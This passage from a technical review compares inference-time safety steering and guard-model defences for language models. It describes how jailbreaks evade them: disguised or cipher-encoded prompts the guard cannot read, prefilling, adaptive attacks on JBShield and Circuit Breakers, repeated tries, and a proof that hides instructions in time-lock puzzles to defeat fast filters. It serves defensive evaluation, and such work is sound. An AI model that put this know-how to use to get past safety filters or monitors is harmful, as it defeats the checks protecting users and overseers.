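The rows can't be ranked, because the models, prompts and judges all differ. AlignBeam's 51% comes from plain harmful requests, SSD's 25% from answers that an attacker had already begun, and SafeProbing's 69% from seven kinds of jailbreak. SecDecoding's result is based on refusal phrases in the first 32 tokens. In CARE and InferenceGuard, the model that guided the answers also judged them.

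Results for the same method can vary widely between papers. SafeDecoding stopped nearly all jailbreaks on Vicuna in its original tests. When Zhao, Wang and colleagues trained new experts with its published code, the average attack success rate fell only from 69% to 67% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 88% to 81% on Mistral 7B. The method also raised accuracy on school mathematics from 81% to 87% on Qwen but lowered it from 49% to 42% on Mistral.

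A fairer comparison needs the same target, prompts and judge for every method. Chawla and colleagues made one with an untuned Qwen2.5 7B, which gave harmful answers to 52.7% of HarmBench requests without steering:

| Method | Harmful answers, 7B guard | Harmful answers, 0.5B guard |
|---|---|---|
| AlignBeam | 1.8% | 19.8% |
| Contrastive decoding | 4.2% | 36.5% |
| Proxy-tuning | 11.4% | 37.7% |
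| SafeDecoding | 12.6% | 40.7% |

AlignBeam did best with both guards, though its developers ran the comparison. The choice of guard mattered more than the choice of method. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter guard with the small one raised the rate of harmful answers by 18 to 32 percentage points, whereas the methods differed by 11 points with the large guard and 21 with the small one. The small guards that keep the operation count low may therefore lose much of the safety. The comparison has no reliable count of over-refusal, so it can't show which method was the most helpful.

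### Long reasoning, code and agents

The helpfulness results in the table come mostly from school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and short conversations. AlignBeam's prompts were single-turn and at most 200 tokens long. None of the table's results measures code quality or the success of an *agent*, a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps.

Two sets of tests from 2026 cover long reasoning. In the SafeSpec experiments, SafeDecoding slowed both large models. In tests by Ri and colleagues, self-checking with rollback raised over-refusal on two of the three models.

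Methods that steer only the opening of an answer add less computation per token as answers get longer, but they also steer a smaller share of the answer. If a model first writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning, SecDecoding's small models run for about the first 6% of that text and stop long before the final answer begins.

A weak guard's suggestions are risky in code, since one wrong token can keep a program from running. For agents, small error rates add up. If a system needlessly changes 5% of safe answers and the errors are independent, a task that requires 20 safe answers has a 64% chance of at least one needless change. Many of those changes would be harmless rewordings, but an agent may not recover from a refused step or an altered command.

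## When the attacker writes the prompt

The extra computation and lost helpfulness are worthwhile only if steering also works against people who try to get around it. In the tests above, most harmful requests were either plain or used a previously published jailbreak. A determined attacker can do more, depending on what they control.

### What the attacker controls

Someone who uses a chat service normally controls only the prompt. In *DOUBTPROBE*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) assume that this attacker can send any text and see the final answer, but cannot see the weights, the hidden states or any unfinished text. A prompt succeeds only if it gets past the defence and makes the target model write something harmful, so a disguise that confuses the guard model is useless if it also confuses the target model.

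This attacker can still use strings of nonsense characters that someone else has optimised on an open model, which sometimes work on closed models too. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tried five kinds of these strings on 100 harmful requests, with 15 tries per request. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 8 to 16% of the requests, compared with 7% when they sent the plain request 15 times. On Claude Sonnet 4, one kind reached 44%, while the other four did no better than the plain request.

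An attacker who uses prefilling also writes the first words of the answer. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker knows which defence is running and designs the attack around it. Someone who runs the target model on their own machine has access to its logits and can leave the guard model out. They could also replace the guard with a harmful model, and Chawla and colleagues warn that the same arithmetic would then steer the target towards harm.

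| What the attacker controls | Methods tested against it |
|---|---|
| A plain harmful request | CARDS, the value filter, InferenceGuard, CARE, most tests of AlignBeam |
| The whole prompt | SafeDecoding, SecDecoding, SSD, SafeSpec, C-SafeGen, Shen and colleagues' gate, AlignBeam on WildJailbreak |
| The prompt and the start of the answer | SafeDecoding, SSD, Shen and colleagues' gate, blockwise search |
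| The prompt, with knowledge of the defence | None of the results above |
| The target model's logits | None, since the attacker can switch the guard model off |

Some of these methods were not designed for the harder cases. Wang and colleagues designed SSD to add one specific safety property to a model, not to stop every type of attack. Einbinder and colleagues' guarantee limits needless interventions, not successful attacks, and their noise test used only random errors. The people who attacked Anthropic's classifiers to earn rewards were more like adaptive attackers, but those classifiers stop answers rather than steer them.

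### Following the answer as it forms

A request filter checks a disguised prompt only once, while a guard model that follows the answer checks again at every token. This helps because an answer that is useful to the attacker usually has to contain something plainly harmful at some point.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, studied jailbreaks on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, comparing each model's hidden states with those it produces for ordinary instructions and for openly malicious ones. At the end of a jailbreak prompt, the hidden states often still looked harmless, but they drifted towards the malicious ones as the model wrote its answer. This happened almost at once in Vicuna but took more than 37 tokens in Llama 2.

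Their system, TrajGuard, monitors this drift in eight of the target model's layers. If the risk score stays above a threshold for three consecutive tokens, the program pauses and prompts the target model itself to judge whether the text is safe. An "unsafe" verdict ends the answer, so TrajGuard is an output classifier and not a steering method. The table gives averages over the four models and 12 types of jailbreak. The third column covers only attacks that put the request in a cipher.

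| Defence | Attack success | Attack success, ciphers | Extra refusals of XSTest prompts (Vicuna) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 29% | – |
| Llama Guard 3 on requests | 23% | 29% | 8.4 points |
| Training the model to review its answers | 19% | 26% | 14.8 points |
| Qwen3Guard on requests | 8% | 19% | 12.4 points |
| TrajGuard | 5% | 14% | 1.5 points |

Llama Guard stopped none of the cipher attacks that worked without it. To answer such a request, the target model has to decode it, and TrajGuard can then detect the result in the hidden states. But the comparison favors TrajGuard, because Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard checked only the requests. They would probably have caught more attacks if they had also checked the answers. Even without the answers, Qwen3Guard did slightly better than TrajGuard on Mistral 7B.

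*TrajGuard* also suggests how long a guard model has to keep checking. Most types of attack took 18 to 33 tokens to detect, but nested stories took 86 on average. By then, SafeDecoding and AlignBeam have long stopped steering, SecDecoding's strength α has faded, and SSD can hardly switch to its strict scheme. These methods depend on the guard model reacting to the prompt or the first words. CARE, the value filter and Shen and colleagues' gate keep checking throughout the answer.

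*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) supports checking throughout generation. It compares checks every 25 tokens with Qi and colleagues' training on recovery examples. The training barely helped Gemma 2 against prompts that a program had reworded to get past refusals. In one test, 94% of attacks succeeded with the training and 92% without it. A probe on the same model's hidden states reduced the success rate from over 50% to 2% across four types of attack. The hidden states apparently still contained a signal of harm that no longer showed in the model's text. But an attack counted as a failure if any check triggered a refusal, so the 2% figure should be reported with an over-refusal rate.

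SafeSpec rewrites a flagged step instead of refusing. When Xu and colleagues made it refuse at the first flag, attack success on Qwen3-32B fell from 7% to 1%, but refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 10% to 73%. Rewriting flagged steps thus lets a program use an oversensitive detector without refusing most borderline questions.

When SafeSpec generated 20 alternatives for each flagged step without inserting its reminder to check for harm, 44% of attacks still succeeded. The alternatives are probably very similar to one another under a strong jailbreak.

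### When the disguise also works on the guard model

The guard model has to read the attacker's text too, and it is usually the less capable of the two models. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five guard models as filters in front of models that accept both images and text. The guards blocked 97% of plain harmful requests but only 43% of the same requests written as computer code. Llama Guard 3 was the exception and still blocked 94%. But it also blocked 61% of harmless requests written as code, up from 10%, so it seems to have reacted to the code as much as to the request.

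Guards that accept only text blocked none of the requests sent as pictures. Transcribing the pictures raised the share blocked to between 67% and 90%, but some guards then also blocked far more harmless requests.

A steering guard can fail in the same way. SecDecoding, for example, sets its steering strength, α, by how much the predictions of a small tuned model and its untuned version differ. If neither small model can interpret a disguised request, they will predict similar tokens, α will stay close to zero, and the target model will answer almost as if it had no guard. This follows from the design, but none of these tests measured how often it happens.

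AlignBeam's results fit this explanation. Averaged over five target models, it raised the refusal rate by 53 percentage points on AdvBench's plain requests, but by only 1.5 points on WildJailbreak's disguised ones, from 19.5% to 21.0%. Phrase matching misses some refusals, but the judge's verdicts also show little improvement. The average share of harmless answers, calculated from the paper's figures for the individual models, rose from 26.8% to 31.4%.

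For the finance model, refusals of disguised requests fell from 42.7% to 33.2%. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to polite refusals that their phrase list misses, and write that the judge found the model safer. Their results contradict the claim about the judge, because the share of answers it rated harmless also fell, from 43.2% to 41.4%.

The paper attributes the small gain to the guard model steering only the first few tokens, so harm can appear later. That may be part of the reason, but DeepSeek-Math's refusals rose by only 3.5 points even with 20 mixed steps instead of six. AlignBeam also made one chat model worse at handling these disguised requests, as the section on costs describes. Both results suggest that the 3-billion-parameter guard often failed to recognise the request, in which case steering for longer wouldn't help much.

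WildJailbreak is a fixed collection of prompts, none of which was written to target AlignBeam. Chawla and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks or multi-turn conversations, so an attacker who studied the method might do even better.

### One request, many tries

Most steering methods make a harmful answer less likely without ruling it out, and an attacker can send the same request again. Suppose each try has a 5% chance of producing a harmful answer. The chance that 20 independent tries all fail is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the attacker has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. With a 1% chance per try, the attacker's chance is still 18%.

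An average attack success rate of 5% could also mean that 5% of requests always get a harmful answer and the other 95% never do. Twenty tries would then succeed for 5% of requests, the same as one try. Luo and Han's results show that real models lie between these extremes. They sent 100 plain harmful requests to undefended models up to 80 times each and counted a request as successful if any try got a harmful answer.

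| Tries per request | Vicuna 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 16% | 7% |
| 15 | 83% | 22% | 7% |
| 36 | 94% | 26% | 8% |
| 80 | 98% | 27% | 11% |

If all requests were equally hard and tries were independent, a 16% success rate after five tries against Llama 3.1 would mean 3.4% per try and 94% after eighty tries. The measured rate after eighty was 27%, so most requests that failed at first kept failing. Against Vicuna, which has weak safety training, repeated tries eventually succeeded on almost every request. Steering could move a model toward either pattern. If the guard model recognises some requests and misses others, repeating a request will usually give the same result, but if it only halves the probability of "Sure", every try gives the attacker a new chance.

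The value filter forbids risky tokens, and SecDecoding at full strength comes close to doing so at the first token. Against such methods, trying again helps the attacker only if the guard model's assessment changes between tries, for example because the target model happens to sample a more innocent opening.

Attackers can also change the type of attack, which usually helps them more than repetition. Zhang and colleagues allowed 11 types and counted a request as broken if any of them worked. Against the best single guard, at least one type worked on 66% of requests with one target model and 82% with another, while a single type succeeded on 17 to 20% on average. None of the combinations they tested on either target brought the share of broken requests down to 40% without refusing at least 70% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests. They tested filters, not steering, but the steering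 papers mostly report averages over attack types, so those papers' figures probably understate the danger in the same way.

A company can make repeated attempts harder by limiting requests or watching for accounts that keep triggering the guard model. To spot those accounts, it would need to record each time the guard model steers an answer, because steering doesn't produce a warning by itself. These measures don't work when the attacker runs the whole system on their own hardware.

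### A hardness result for weaker filters

Better training might make a small guard model harder to fool, but there may be a limit to how much it can help. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no filter that is much faster than the model can reliably recognise harmful prompts.

The main theorem has four assumptions:

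1. The filter runs much faster than the target model. Otherwise a developer could use the filter in place of the model.
2. The developer can send the target model prompts while training the filter, but the filter has no full access to the model's weights.
3. Innocent prompts vary a great deal, as they do in ordinary use.
4. *Time-lock puzzles* exist. These are puzzles that take little work to create but a fixed amount of computing to solve, and extra processors don't shorten the time because each step needs the result of the one before.

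The fourth assumption is standard in cryptography, though unproven. Whoever makes the puzzle knows a shortcut, so someone with little computing power can create a puzzle that takes, say, a million steps to solve without the shortcut.

In the proof, a harmful instruction sits inside such a puzzle, and the puzzle sits inside a text that looks like any innocent prompt. The target model can run a million steps, enough to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a filter that can run only 10,000 steps can't solve it. If the filter could still distinguish these prompts from innocent ones, it would have gained information about the solution in too few steps to solve the puzzle, which contradicts the fourth assumption. The filter therefore has to pass both kinds of prompt or block both.

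The theorem proves only that such a target model exists. Ball and colleagues construct a model that searches for hidden puzzles and follows what it finds, and they concede that this behaviour may be contrived. Nothing in ordinary training would lead a model to do this. They respond that in cryptography, weaknesses that first looked artificial have led to real attacks. The cipher attacks above already show a more ordinary version of the problem, in which the target model could decode a request that Llama Guard couldn't.

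Under other theorems in the paper, even a filter slower than the model fails if the model shares a secret key with the attacker, and filters that rewrite prompts fail if the hidden message survives the edits. Another result covers output filters, including ones with more computing power than the model, but it concerns answers whose harm shows only in their consequences, such as a business plan that quietly leads a company to exclude certain clients. The harm in a plain explanation of how to defeat a security tag is easier to recognise.

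None of these theorems is about steering, so applying them to it takes a further argument. At the first token, a separate small guard model has only the prompt as input. If it steered more strongly towards a refusal for the puzzle prompts than for innocent ones, the strength of its steering could be used to tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out for a fast program. The guard would therefore have to steer the answers to both or to neither. This extension seems sound as long as the guard model computes its correction from the prompt alone.

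The argument gets weaker once the target model has solved the puzzle and begun to write harmful text, because the guard model can read that text without solving anything. SSD and the gate from Shen and colleagues also compare the guard's predictions with the target's, and the target's probabilities may already reflect the hidden instruction before it has written a word. A guard that takes in the target's hidden states, like the one in the value filter, benefits even more from the target's work. The theorem's assumptions exclude this kind of access. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters outside the model's internals. If anything, that conclusion favours small guards that use hidden states over those that read only text.

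### Attackers who know the defence

Guards with access to hidden states can still be vulnerable to adaptive attacks. JBShield, which detects jailbreaks from the target model's hidden states, had a reported attack success rate of 0% in some settings. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, attacked it on Llama 3 8B with full knowledge of how it worked. Their attacks succeeded 46.2% of the time on average and 53.4% in the strongest setting. Recalibrating the detector with more examples didn't solve the problem. Up to 30.7% of attacks succeeded against a second version, which tries to counteract attacks as well as detect them.

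They then built a new detector that checks several layers and several positions in the prompt, and attacked it, again with full knowledge of it. The best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computing. This is encouraging, but the same people designed the detector and the attack, and someone else may find a better attack. Both attacks also required the target model's weights, so a customer of a closed service would find them harder to carry out.

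Defenses that retrain the model have the same problem. Derya and Sunar cite earlier work that broke Circuit Breakers, a method that retrains a model to disrupt harmful internal states, with only three changes to an existing attack. The modified attack succeeded on every request with both released models. It too needed access to the model's internals.

Fixed attacks lose their value as tests when developers train against them. In Luo and Han's experiments, DAN prompts worked on 95% of requests with Vicuna, but on none with GPT-4o and 1% with Claude Sonnet 4. A defence that stops such prompts on Vicuna may add no protection to a newer model. Some disguises still worked on these newer models. Within 36 tries, the most successful type got harmful answers from GPT-4o on 98% of requests and from Claude Sonnet 4 on 60%.

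The obvious next step would be to let one informed attacker loose on steering, filtering and training in turn. The available comparisons each cover a part of this:

- *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (2025) compares training with steering. Over 12 combinations of model and attack, an average of 8.8% of attacks succeeded against a model trained alongside a learning attacker, and 11.9% against SafeDecoding. On less common disguises, the figures were 15.0% and 21.9%. But when the learning attacker itself took on the trained model, it succeeded 17.5% of the time, about twice the average for the fixed attacks. It never faced SafeDecoding, and the paper warns that the result doesn't show which defence would hold up better against it.
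- *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* compares filters under equal conditions and leaves out steering and training. Its strongest combination used five guard models with 43 billion parameters in total, plus a safety reminder in the prompt. On two small models from 2026, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it removed 96 to 100% of successful attacks, and about 8% of harmless XSTest prompts got refusals. Luo and Han had chosen the attacks for their success against undefended models, so none of them targets the filters.
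- *TrajGuard* compares filtering, training and a monitor that follows the answer, but none of its defences steers, and it leaves attackers with full access as an open problem.

Training does slightly better than steering in the first of these comparisons, and large combinations of filters do very well in the second. Neither result shows how SSD, the value filter or CARE would perform against an attacker who had studied them.

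### What a fair test needs

In a fair test, all the defences would protect the same target model, and the attacker would know how each one works. For open guard models, the attacker should also have the weights, because anyone can download them. The attacker would also be able to choose a different type of attack for each defence, because a prompt designed to evade an output classifier may be poorly suited to attacking a guard that steers only the first six tokens.

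Every defence should face the same number of tries, and a request should count as broken if any try succeeds. Small test sets can miss failures that repeated tries would expose. If none of 100 requests gets a harmful answer on the first try, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, an attacker would have about a 45% chance of succeeding within 20 independent tries.

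A judge needs to check complete answers, but judges make mistakes. Luo and Han labelled 150 answers from defended models by hand. The best of four judge models agreed with their labels 90% of the time, and the worst agreed 75% of the time. With an error rate of 10%, a measured difference of two or three points between defences means little unless people check a sample.

Finally, the researchers should measure over-refusal with the same guard model, steering strength and thresholds they used to get the attack results. SafeSpec's variant that refuses at the first flag would come out ahead in almost any comparison based only on attack success, but it would probably also refuse the shop owner.
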